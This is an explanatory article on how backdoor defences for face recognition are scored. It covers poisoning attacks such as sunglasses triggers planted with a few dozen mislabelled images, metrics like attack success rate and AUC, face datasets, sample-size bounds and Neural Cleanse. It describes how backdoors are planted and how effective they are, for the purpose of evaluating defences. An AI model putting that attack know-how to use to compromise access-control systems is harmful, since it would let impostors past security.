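# Evaluating backdoor defences on face recognition benchmarks: metrics for trigger detection, trigger removal and recognition accuracy

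## Backdoors in face recognition and the scores used to judge defences

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In face recognition, the trigger is often something a person can wear, such as glasses, a patch or a pattern of make-up. The backdoored model recognises faces without the trigger normally, but it identifies a face with the trigger as the target identity, the person the attacker chose in advance. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, someone who knows this can wear them to get through a door that only a colleague is authorised to open.

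An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test photographs do not contain the trigger. Researchers have built defences that try to detect tampered models or images, or to cancel the trigger's effect. They report the results as percentages that have similar names but measure different things, so a defence can do very well on one and badly on another.

### How a face recogniser works

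*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a full face recognition system as a chain of programs. A detector finds the face, and an alignment step turns it to a standard position. An antispoofing model checks that the face belongs to a live person and is not a printed photo. A feature extractor then converts the face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in the system studied). Finally, a matcher compares the embedding with those in the gallery, the file of faces that people supplied when they enrolled.

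Matching is used for verification and identification. Verification is one-to-one, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Identification is one-to-many, so the system searches the whole gallery for the person in the picture. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that this search can become much harder as the gallery grows.

Engineers commonly train the extractor, a neural network, as a classifier. They give it photographs labelled with names and adjust its weights so that its answers match the labels more often. The last layer has one output for each person in the training data. In closed-set recognition, the system only has to identify those people, so it picks the person whose output has the highest value.

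Closed-set recognition is awkward in practice because the network must be retrained for every new employee. Open-set recognition avoids this by dropping the network's last layer and comparing embeddings in pairs, often by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold, and it can compare people who were not in the training data. According to *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017), the embeddings of the two least similar photographs of one person should still be closer together than those of any photographs of two different people. This is difficult for a network trained on a different task. *SphereFace2* (2021) points out that the network is trained to sort faces among known names but tested on comparing pairs.

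Biometrics specialists also use "open-set" to mean that the person at the camera may not be enrolled. The usual example is an airport watch list, which most passengers are not on. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed that the watch list is the general case, with verification as the special case where the gallery holds one person and closed-set identification as the special case where false acceptances are ruled out. For backdoors, the first question is whether the people were in the training data, because the answer determines what counts as a successful attack. The attacker wants a closed-set system to give a wrong name and an open-set system to wrongly match two embeddings.

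Most published backdoor research on faces uses closed-set classifiers. Le Roux and colleagues rightly criticise this, since state-of-the-art systems compare embeddings. It still makes sense to start with the closed-set scores, because they are simpler and most defences report them.

### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

Suppose a company replaces its badges with a face recogniser, a scenario that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) use to motivate their experiments in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. An insider who helps collect the training photographs pastes the same purple sunglasses onto pictures of several people and labels every picture with the name of an employee who can enter most rooms. These poisoned images show different faces but the same sunglasses, so the easiest way for the network to fit the labels is to associate the sunglasses with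 the employee's name. After training, the network identifies anyone wearing the sunglasses as that employee and everyone else by their own name.

Chen and colleagues worked with about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and needed only 57 poisoned images to make the network identify more than 90% of the faces with sunglasses as the target. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the attack by superimposing the sunglasses on the faces of 180 people. The resulting network correctly identified 97.8% of clean inputs, and the backdoor worked 100% of the time.

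A poisoned image is used in training, while a triggered image is shown to the finished model with the trigger present. The two need not look alike. In one variant, Chen and colleagues blended the sunglasses into the training images at 20% strength, which made them hard for a person to see, and used full-strength sunglasses at test time. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images. A detector that easily finds the sunglasses in test images might therefore miss them in the training data.

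Le Roux and colleagues write poisoning as a function that turns an image x with label y into the pair (T(x), A(y)), where T adds the trigger and A may alter the label. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), two families dominate the literature. They differ in whether A changes the label. In dirty-label poisoning, also called "corrupted-label" or "poison-label" poisoning, the attacker changes the label to the target identity, as in the sunglasses example. In clean-label poisoning the label stays correct, so the attacker alters only pictures of the target.

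A person who looks at a dirty-labelled picture can see that the label is wrong. Dirty-label attacks also require access to the labelling process, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) observes. Clean-label attacks avoid both problems but are weaker. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) first added the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class, using pictures of everyday things such as birds and horses. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate exceeded 50% for just one class, because the network could already classify those pictures by their normal features without relying on the trigger. The attack worked once they also altered the pictures slightly, so that the network found them harder to classify but a human still agreed with the label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that even with such refinements, clean-label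 attacks generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often than dirty-label attacks. A low success rate after a defence against a clean-label attack therefore means little without the success rate before the defence.

### What a defence can judge or change

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, groups defences by the stage at which they act and by their inputs and outputs. Scores are easier to interpret if defences are grouped by what they assess or change, which gives four types.

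A detection method may judge a whole model, for example when someone downloads a recogniser and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. Each model gets a yes-or-no verdict, so measuring a detection rate requires a collection of models, some backdoored and some clean. A method that detects 19 of 20 backdoored models does not identify which visitors are wearing a trigger.

A detector may judge training images, so that poisoned ones can be removed or corrected and the next model has no backdoor. A high detection rate can be misleading here. If an attacker had planted 570 sunglasses pictures and a filter caught 90% of them, 57 would remain, which was enough for the attack by Chen and colleagues to work. The only way to tell whether the filter helped is to train a model on the filtered data and attack it.

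A defence may instead use a detector to accept or reject each image at test time, when the recogniser is already in use and may well contain a backdoor. Rejecting an image that contains a trigger stops the attack, but the system still has not identified the person in it.

Finally, a defence may change the trigger's effect, either by altering the model (removing suspicious neurons, or training further on clean images) or by altering the picture so that the recogniser names the right person. Such a defence need not detect anything, and it is judged by the name the recogniser gives. The share of poisoned data used in the test also affects the result. When Wu and colleagues varied this share on small object images, attacks against several defences based on further training succeeded more often as the share rose, then sharply less often at the highest shares. A defence tested only at a high poisoning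 level can therefore look better than it is.

A score for one of these four objects says nothing direct about another.

### The closed-set scores, computed on one example

The invented counts below describe a single hypothetical test of a backdoored recogniser on 900 clean images and 100 triggered images. None of the triggered images shows the target. A detector flags suspicious images, a second program tries to repair them, and the recogniser then names the person in every image.

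| Images | Number | Named as the person shown | Wrongly named as the target | Named as someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, not flagged | 855 | 838 | 0 | 17 |
| Clean, flagged and repaired | 45 | 35 | 0 | 10 |
| Triggered, not flagged | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Triggered, flagged and repaired | 80 | 60 | 6 | 14 |

Each score is a fraction, and the denominator deserves as much attention as the result.

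| Score | Numerator | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Clean images named correctly | All clean images | 873/900 = 97.0% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Triggered images of people other than the target, named as the target | All triggered images of people other than the target | 25/100 = 25% |
| Recovery accuracy | Triggered images named as the person shown | All triggered images | 60/100 = 60% |
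| Detection rate (recall) | Triggered images flagged | All triggered images | 80/100 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | Clean images flagged | All clean images | 45/900 = 5% |
| Precision | Triggered images flagged | All flagged images | 80/125 = 64% |
| Detector accuracy | Triggered images flagged plus clean images not flagged | All images | 935/1,000 = 93.5% |

When a defence filters training data, the three detection scores measure how well it detects poisoned samples instead of triggered ones. Many papers, including *BackdoorBench*, call recovery accuracy "robust accuracy".

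Detector accuracy is the least useful number in the table. A detector that flags nothing is 90% accurate, because it gets the 900 clean images right and the 100 triggered ones wrong. The working detector above is only 3.5 percentage points more accurate, even though it detects 80% of the triggered images and the other detects none.

ASR and recovery accuracy need not add up to 100%. In the example they add up to 85%, because the recogniser matched the other 15 images to neither the attacker's target nor the correct person. Wu and colleagues use the shortfall from 100% to measure how often a defence stops the attack without restoring the right answer. On their four datasets, none of which contains faces, the shortfall grew as the number of classes rose from 10 to 200. If the pattern holds for faces, recovery should be harder in a recogniser trained to identify a thousand people than in one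 trained to identify ten.

With the same detector, the results change considerably depending on how the system handles flagged images. If it turned flagged visitors away instead of repairing their images, ASR would fall slightly, to 19%, because the six failed repairs would no longer let an attacker in. Recovery accuracy would fall to zero. Clean accuracy would drop to 838/900, or 93.1%, if a refused visitor counts as an error.

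Changing the denominator can also make a repair step look better. The step correctly repaired 60 of the 80 triggered images that reached it, which is 75%, but only 60% of all 100 triggered images. Only the 60% figure includes the 20 attacks that the detector missed.

These results need to be compared with those of the undefended model. In this example, the same recogniser with no defence identifies 882 of the clean images correctly (98.0%), and labels 95 of the triggered images as the target and 3 as the person shown. The defence therefore cuts ASR by 70 points and clean accuracy by one point. Wu and colleagues combine such changes into a defence effectiveness rate, which is the fall in ASR, minus the fall in clean accuracy, plus one, all divided by two. A rise in either ASR or clean accuracy counts as zero. The example scores (0.70 − 0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.845. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so 0.845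 is a smaller improvement than it looks. The formula also leaves out recovery. If the recogniser had misidentified all 60 repaired faces as people other than the target, the score would still be 0.845. Their companion measure, the robust improvement rate, replaces the fall in ASR with the gain in recovery accuracy, and the example scores 0.78 on it.

Real detection figures can be much lower than the invented ones and still be of some use. Tsipras and colleagues hid 100 dirty-label images among 50,000 and ranked all the images by how badly their labels fitted, according to a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples. About 20 of the 300 most suspicious images were poisoned, which gives a detection rate of 20% and a precision of about 7%. Both are poor, but a person looking through those 300 images would find about 20 with obviously wrong labels and the same odd pattern in the corner, and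 would know something was wrong.

### Why the attack success rate leaves out the target

Tsipras and colleagues define ASR as a conditional probability, Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t], which is the chance that the model f names the target t when the trigger is on the image, given that the image shows someone else. The condition is necessary because naming the target is correct when the image shows the target, even with the trigger on it, and so doesn't count as a successful attack.

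The size of the error depends on how many people are in the test. With ten people and equally many pictures of each, a perfect recogniser with no backdoor would show an ASR of 10% if the target's pictures were included, and no defence could legitimately lower it. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) avoids this error for one group of attacks by computing ASR on the 9,000 test images from the nine classes other than the target. Chen and colleagues do not state this exclusion in their definition, but with 1,283 people and an even spread of pictures, including the target would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Including the target also invalidates the arithmetic of the previous section, because one picture can then count as both a successful attack and a recovery, and the two scores can add up to more than 100%.

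Chen and colleagues' recogniser outputs a name only when its probability exceeds 0.85, and otherwise outputs "not sure". A "not sure" counts neither as a success for the attacker nor as a recovery, so the system can have a lower ASR than it would if the same network always had to output a name.

### Thresholds, ROC curves and rare attacks

Most detectors give each image a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more triggered images and stops more innocent people. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces it to one number:

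AUC = ∫₀¹ (detection rate) d(false alarm rate)

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not require choosing a threshold, but it also averages over thresholds that no one would use.

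A detector with a higher AUC can catch fewer triggered images when few false alarms are allowed. For example, two new detectors could score the same 900 clean and 100 triggered images. Detector A scores 18 clean images, perhaps of people in unusual glasses, above every triggered image and the other 882 below all the triggered ones, so its AUC is 882/900, or 0.98. Detector B scores 90 triggered images above every clean one and scatters the other ten at random among the clean images, for an AUC of about 0.95. If false alarms at a gate must be limited to 1% of ordinary visitors, which is nine of the 900, detector A catches no triggered images, because any threshold low enough to flag one would also flag the 18 clean images. Detector B catches at least 90 at the same limit.

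A 1% false alarm rate is not especially strict either. With 10,000 visitors a day, it means stopping 100 innocent people. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) also argues that, for rare events in general, the low end of the false alarm scale is usually the part of interest. It describes an AUC that covers only that part. On this partial AUC, measured up to a 1% false alarm rate, detector A scores zero and detector B scores about 0.90 of the maximum. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) likewise recommends cutting the curve off at a false alarm rate that people can handle. Reporting the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate is simpler still.

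Precision has a related problem because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. In the worked example, one image in ten carried a trigger, and precision was 64%. At a real door, the share might be one visit in 10,000. Over a million visits, the same detector would catch 80 of 100 attacks and raise 49,995 false alarms, for a precision of 0.16%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns that precision and recall can mislead when a test inflates the share of rare cases. Backdoor tests nearly always inflate it, because otherwise they would contain too few attacks to measure detection.

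### The two error rates of open-set recognition

A system that compares embeddings has no fixed list of names, so its accuracy is not simply the share of clean images given the right name. It is measured instead by two error rates at a similarity threshold T. The false match rate, FMR(T), is the share of comparisons between different people whose similarity reaches T. The false non-match rate, FNMR(T), is the share of comparisons between images of the same person whose similarity falls below T. Raising T lowers FMR and raises FNMR. If 5 of 10,000 different-person comparisons reach the threshold and 30 of 1,000 same-person comparisons miss it, FMR is 0.05% and FNMR is 3%. Both rates are needed to describe a recogniser's accuracy. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told reporters that no single percentage can state it (Route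 Fifty, *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018).

"False alarm" has two meanings here, and a system can have many false alarms of one kind and few of the other. In watch-list work, as in Günther and colleagues, it means an unknown person whom the system matches to somebody in the gallery. In backdoor detection, it means a clean image that the detector flags.

FMR and FNMR, as usually measured, give little information about backdoors. The international standard for biometric performance testing, ISO/IEC (2021), explicitly excludes error rates for people deliberately trying to subvert the system. The usual false match rate measures how often the recogniser mistakes one stranger for another by chance. A backdoored recogniser can have a very low rate because the strangers in the test are not wearing the trigger glasses. To measure the backdoor, testers have to repeat the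 different-person comparisons with the trigger present, and decide who wears it and when.

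## The face datasets and how small an error they can reveal

Every score in the previous section is a fraction of some set of photographs, and face studies nearly always draw these from the same few collections. Researchers gathered most of the collections from the web, largely pictures of celebrities and politicians, to study ordinary recognition. Nobody designed them for backdoor tests, so each study adds its own triggers, picks its own people and splits the images into training and test sets.

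### The datasets

| Dataset | Size | Images per person | Original purpose | Usual role in backdoor studies | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 13,233 images, 5,749 people | 2.3 | Deciding whether two photographs show the same person | Closed-set classifier for a few people; accuracy check for open-set recognisers | Archive still listed for download in 2026 |
| PubFig | 58,797 images, 200 people | About 294 | Verification using facial attributes | Closed-set classifier | A list of web addresses, many now dead |
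| YouTube Faces | 3,425 videos, 1,595 people | About 2 videos | Deciding whether two videos show the same person | Closed-set classifier trained on single frames | Offered to researchers by its creators |
| VGGFace2 | 3.31 million images, 9,131 people | About 363 | Training recognisers to cope with pose and age | Closed-set classifier for selected people; training extractors | Oxford withdrew its download; copies circulate |
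| CelebA | 202,599 images, 10,177 people | About 20 | Recognising attributes such as smiles and glasses | Training and testing detectors | Free for non-commercial research |
| CASIA-WebFace | 494,414 images, 10,575 people | About 47 | Training extractors | Training extractors, clean or poisoned | Originally on application; copies circulate |
| MS-Celeb-1M | About 10 million images, 100,000 people | About 100 | Recognising celebrities on a large scale | Training extractors, clean or poisoned | Microsoft withdrew it in 2019; copies circulate |

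*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007) describes LFW, the oldest dataset, which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues built from news photographs on the web. They kept the faces that an automatic face detector had found and that they could name. The large sets came later, when neural networks needed more training data. CASIA-WebFace's creators, quoted on LFW's official page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, encouraged others to train on their images and report the results on LFW. Many groups still train on one dataset and test on another.

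A dataset's availability affects whether anyone can repeat a study. LFW's official page gives a checksum (a short code computed from the file) for each main archive, so two laboratories can confirm that they have the same images. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents also lists the archive that Huang and colleagues released. PubFig's creators published only web addresses, so teams that download it in different years get different images. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M amid criticism that it contained people who had never agreed to be in it, but copies and cleaned-up versions were already in circulation and remained in use. Unofficial copies are a further problem for backdoor research because someone could have poisoned them, which is hard to check without the official version.

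### From comparing pairs to naming a few people

Huang and colleagues built LFW for pair matching, now usually called verification. The final test has ten subsets, each with 300 matched and 300 mismatched pairs. Researchers train on nine subsets and test on the tenth, repeat this until they have tested on every subset, and report the mean accuracy with its standard error. The recogniser is always tested on people who do not appear in the training subsets.

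A closed-set backdoor study cannot follow this protocol, because the target identity has to be in the training data. Researchers instead choose people with many photographs and divide each person's photographs between training and testing. LFW is a poor source for this, since 4,069 of its 5,749 people have only one image. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) used the 12 people with the most images. They have 1,560 images in total, about 12% of LFW's images, but make up only 0.2% of its people.

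This changes the difficulty, because the recogniser chooses among 12 people and has been trained on dozens of photographs of most of them, whereas in the original test it has been trained on neither person. Some test photographs may also have near-duplicates in the training data. Huang and colleagues removed copies of the same photograph but kept pictures that different photographers had taken almost simultaneously from slightly different angles. The original protocol would put both pictures in training or both in the test. When researchers divide one person's photographs at random, one picture can end up in training and the other in the test, and the recogniser may get the second right because it has memorised the first.

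The baseline also changes from the original test, where a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. George W. Bush accounts for 530 of the 1,560 images, so a program that always answered "Bush" would be 34% accurate on a test set with the same proportions. A clean accuracy "on LFW" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of people, the number of images of each and how the researchers split the images. Even two closed-set studies are comparable only if these match.

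Similar problems can arise with other datasets. Chen and colleagues used roughly 470 YouTube Faces frames per person for the sunglasses attack, and neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. If the frames were split at random into training and test sets, nearly every test image would have a near-copy in the training data. Splitting by video would largely avoid this. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a face recognition defence partly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles rather than faces.

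### How close recognisers are to the ceiling on LFW

The original pair test leaves almost no room for improvement. Biometric Update's *Sighthound boasts LFW benchmark results for its facial recognition system* gives earlier best scores of 99.63% for Google and 99.77% for Baidu, both from about 2015. Zelenkova and colleagues cite 99.85% for the VarGFaceNet network, and Biometric Update lists a claim of 99.87% by the company Camvi. On 6,000 pairs, these four scores correspond to about 22, 14, 9 and 8 errors.

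Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. The official page lists seven pairs in the final test that are labelled as matched but show two different people. The maintainers ask users not to correct them, so that new scores remain comparable with old ones. A perfect recogniser would therefore be marked wrong on seven pairs and score 99.88%. Camvi's claimed score is one pair lower. Differences this small cannot rank recognisers, let alone show whether a defence has slightly damaged one.

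Almost all the mismatched pairs are also easy to tell apart because people were paired at random, according to Fine-grained LFW, a variant that the official page links to. It replaces them with 3,000 pairs of people who look alike. A stricter threshold makes the task harder too, as *LFW Dataset*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, shows with the original photographs. Idiap measured how often recognisers correctly identified enrolled people while limiting how often they matched unknown people to someone in the gallery. At a limit of 10%, the best recogniser and another, CasiaNET, look almost equally good, with rates of 99.6% and 96.81%. At a limit of 0.1%, their rates fall to 93.13% and 13.13%.

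LFW's maintainers warn that it is very difficult to extrapolate from verification to identification, which most closed-set backdoor studies test. They say they published the dataset to help research on verification, not to vet commercial products. LFW has very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women, and many ethnic groups barely appear. It is too small to support strong conclusions about any of these groups. Poor lighting, extreme poses, low resolution and strong occlusion, where something covers part of the face, are also uncommon. The shortage of occluded faces matters here because many triggers are worn on the face. If a detector's clean test images contain few sunglasses or scarves, its measured false alarm rate may be much lower than it would be at a building entrance in winter.

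### What NIST measures instead

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates commercial and prototype recognisers on much larger collections of photographs. Its programme was long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, but NIST has since split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and a separate programme for other kinds of image analysis.

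The main FRTE score for verification is the FNMR at a threshold that keeps the FMR very low. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises the results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology competes in the evaluation and calculated the summary's medians from NIST's table, which lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers.

| Photographs compared | FMR allowed | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
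|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

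Error rates here depend heavily on the type of photograph, which a single LFW score cannot show. The median recogniser rejects fewer than one in 200 genuine mugshot pairs, but more than one in eight genuine pairs when a photograph comes from an unattended kiosk. Kiosk photographs show a cooperative person in front of a machine, so they are closer than press photographs to what a camera at the door would capture in the backdoor scenarios.

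The best reported error rates depend on the date of the report. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) says that NIST's report of 1 September listed leading error rates of 0.53% in the kiosk comparison and 0.16% for two border photographs. Both are well below the best figures in Neurotechnology's summary seven weeks later. The best mugshot result was 0.20% in both the report and the summary. Ten algorithms were within 0.01 percentage points of each other on mugshots, a difference of one error in 10,000 genuine comparisons. On LFW, a single pair changes the result by 0.017 points, which is more than that difference.

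NIST tests identification separately. It counts a miss when a search does not return the right person from the gallery with a score at or above the threshold, and calls the share of searches that miss the false negative identification rate. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* explains that NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to limit false positives to 0.3% of searches. In the September 2026 results, one new entrant, TrueSight, missed in 0.05% of searches with about 640,000 people in the gallery and 0.06% with three million, but did less well in the largest galleries. From 30 November 2026, new entrants must first achieve an FNMR of at most 2.5% at an FMR of one in a million when comparing visa and border photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*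 (2026) reports that about three in ten algorithms with a result on that comparison do not meet this requirement.

LFW is too small to test whether a system meets a required FMR of one in a million. At that rate, its 3,000 mismatched pairs would produce an average of 0.003 false matches. A million people, by contrast, can form about 500 billion pairs.

### How many test images a rate needs

Suppose a defence correctly repairs all 50 triggered images in a test. Its measured recovery accuracy is 100%, but a defence that fails on average once in every 50 images would also have a good chance of a perfect score. We therefore need to know how low the true recovery accuracy could be without making a perfect score very unlikely.

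If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in n trials is pⁿ. The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the values of p for which the observed result would not be too unlikely. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end. With no failures, the upper end is 100%, and the lower end is the value of p that satisfies

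pⁿ = 0.025, so p = (0.025)^(1/n).

For n = 50, the lower bound is 92.9%, so a defence with a perfect score could still fail on 7% of triggered images.

The rule of three estimates the largest plausible error rate, q, after n trials without an error. It uses a one-sided 95% confidence bound, so q satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = −2.996, and since ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, q is about 3/n.

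| Trials, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate (two-sided 95%) | Upper bound on the error rate (rule of three, one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.2% | 15% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 6% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 3% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 99.88% | 0.1% |

If a recogniser made no false matches in LFW's 3,000 mismatched pairs, its FMR could still be about 0.1%, which is a thousand times the FMR NIST uses for border photographs. That figure comes from the one-sided bound, 3/n. The two-sided interval uses about 3.7/n and gives 0.12%. Either is reasonable, but a paper should state which it uses.

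The same formulas give the size of test needed. To show with one-sided 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of triggered images, it must be tested on about 300 triggered images without a miss. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Showing that the FMR is below one in a million takes about three million comparisons without a false match. Any error increases the number needed; with one miss, the 1% limit takes 473 images.

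For rates well away from 0% and 100%, the 95% margin is approximately ±1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Measuring an attack success rate of about 20% to within five points takes roughly 250 triggered images, and measuring it to within one point takes more than 6,000. Here n is the number of triggered images, not the size of the dataset, so 100 triggered images give the same margin whether they come from LFW or MS-Celeb-1M.

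Small losses of clean accuracy need a slightly different calculation, because researchers usually test the same images before and after the defence. Suppose a recogniser gets 882 of 900 images right before a defence retrains it and 873 after. If nine images went from right to wrong and none the other way, chance would produce a split this one-sided only once in 256 tests. If 24 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the net loss is the same, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone, so a paper should also report how many images changed in each direction.

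### Why repeated images of one person are not independent trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but photographs of the same person are not independent. If a trigger fails on someone because of thick glasses or a fringe that hides it, it will probably fail in most of that person's photographs, so the hundredth photograph of one person adds much less information than the first photograph of someone new.

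Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If n images come from people with m images each, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two images of the same person, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a defence succeeds on all 1,000 images in a test with ten people and 100 triggered images of each, the lower bound on its success rate is 99.6% when the images are independent (ρ = 0). If ρ is 0.1, the effective number of images is about 92 and the bound falls to roughly 96%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is about 20 and the bound is 83%. If every photograph of a person gives the same result (ρ = 1), the effective number is ten and the bound is 69%.

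These values of ρ are only illustrations. A perfect score gives no way to estimate the real value, because there are no failures to check for clustering in particular people. Resampling whole people instead of single images gives a more realistic interval when there are some failures, but it doesn't help with a perfect score, because every resample is perfect too. The cautious course is to report both the number of people and the number of images, and to calculate a bound from each. The bound based on images applies only to the people in the test, and only if their photographs are a fair sample of how they will appear on camera. A claim about new people depends mainly on how many people the researchers tested.

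Pairs have the same problem. A hundred people form 4,950 different pairs, but each person appears in 99 of them, so one person whose face the recogniser easily confuses with others could cause many false matches. The bound for 4,950 independent comparisons therefore does not apply.

The images in a test usually share a trained model as well. Retraining the network with a different random start or different poisoned images can produce a stronger or weaker backdoor, and testing one model on more photographs won't reveal this variation. LFW's original protocol partly addresses this by training ten recognisers, one for each test subset. Huang and colleagues caution that the standard error may still be somewhat too small because the ten training sets overlap.

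## Neural Cleanse and the test of whether a model is backdoored

A company that buys or downloads a face recogniser may want to check it for a backdoor before installing it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) proposed an early method for this and tested it on several face recognisers. The method needs the model and some correctly labelled clean photographs, but no poisoned images and no knowledge of the trigger. Newer detectors do better, and researchers have since built backdoors that the method misses. But Neural Cleanse is still a common baseline, and some newer defences reconstruct triggers in almost the same way.

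### Searching for the smallest pattern

For each identity, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the recogniser mistake everyone for that person. The pattern normally has to cover much of each photograph, but if the person is the target of a backdoor, a pattern no larger than the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore checks whether any of the patterns is unusually small.

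A pattern consists of colours, Δ, and a mask, m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the photograph x there. The altered photograph is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

at each pixel, so a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. The size of the pattern, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values. A solid square of 24 by 24 pixels has size 576.

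For each candidate target t, the program looks for the mask and colours that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean photographs. Here f is the recogniser, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the recogniser gives t a low probability. The first term favours patterns that make everyone look like t, and the second favours small ones. The program starts from some pattern and repeatedly changes all its values slightly in the direction that lowers the total. It also adjusts the weight λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the photographs end up with the name t.

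The search has to run once for every identity, and with 1,283 identities it took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the identities by pattern size settled after about a dozen steps. They therefore stopped most of the searches early and completed only those for the 100 identities with the smallest patterns, plus 100 random ones to show what sizes were normal, which cut the time to 1.3 hours.

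### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse decides whether a pattern is unusually small by comparing its size with the sizes of the patterns for the other identities. It measures the spread of the sizes with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is their median distance from the median. One or two extreme values hardly affect the MAD.

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags an identity if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

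Suppose a recogniser knows nine people, and the smallest patterns for them have sizes 30, 84, 90, 96, 100, 104, 110, 115 and 121. The median is 100. The distances from it are 70, 16, 10, 4, 0, 4, 10, 15 and 21, and their median, the MAD, is 10. The first person's index is 70/(1.4826 × 10), or 4.7, so Neural Cleanse flags that person as a target. The next smallest pattern has an index of 1.1. If the other sizes were spread three times as widely around 100, the MAD would be 30 and the same pattern of size 30 would have an index of 1.6, so Neural Cleanse would miss the backdoor.

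Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This does not limit false alarms to 5% of clean models, because any identity in a model can exceed the threshold. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean identities would exceed it at the small end, or about 29 out of 1,283. The clean model with 1,283 identities had none, while its backdoored version had 23 in addition to the real target. The normal distribution is evidently a poor guide here, so the false alarm rate has to be measured on clean models.

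### The 2019 results on faces

Wang and colleagues trained two backdoored face recognisers themselves. They made one of these, the PubFig model, by retraining the last four layers of an existing VGG-Face network on only 5,850 images. They obtained two more from another team, which had modified an already trained VGG-Face recogniser and designed the triggers to strongly activate particular neurons.

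| Model | People | Trigger | Clean accuracy (without backdoor) | ASR | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Faces | 1,283 | White square, 5 × 5 pixels | 97.50% (98.14%) | 97.20% | 3.91 |
| PubFig | 65 | White square, 24 × 24 pixels | 95.69% (98.31%) | 97.03% | Above 3 |
| VGG-Face, square | 2,622 | Square, 7% of the image | 70.80% (77.2%) | 99.90% | Above 3 |
| VGG-Face, watermark | 2,622 | Text and symbol, 7% of the image | 71.40% (77.2%) | 97.60% | Above 3 |

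The clean versions all had indices below 2, so the method classified every model correctly. All the triggers were marks added digitally to the images, unlike the glasses and hats in later retests.

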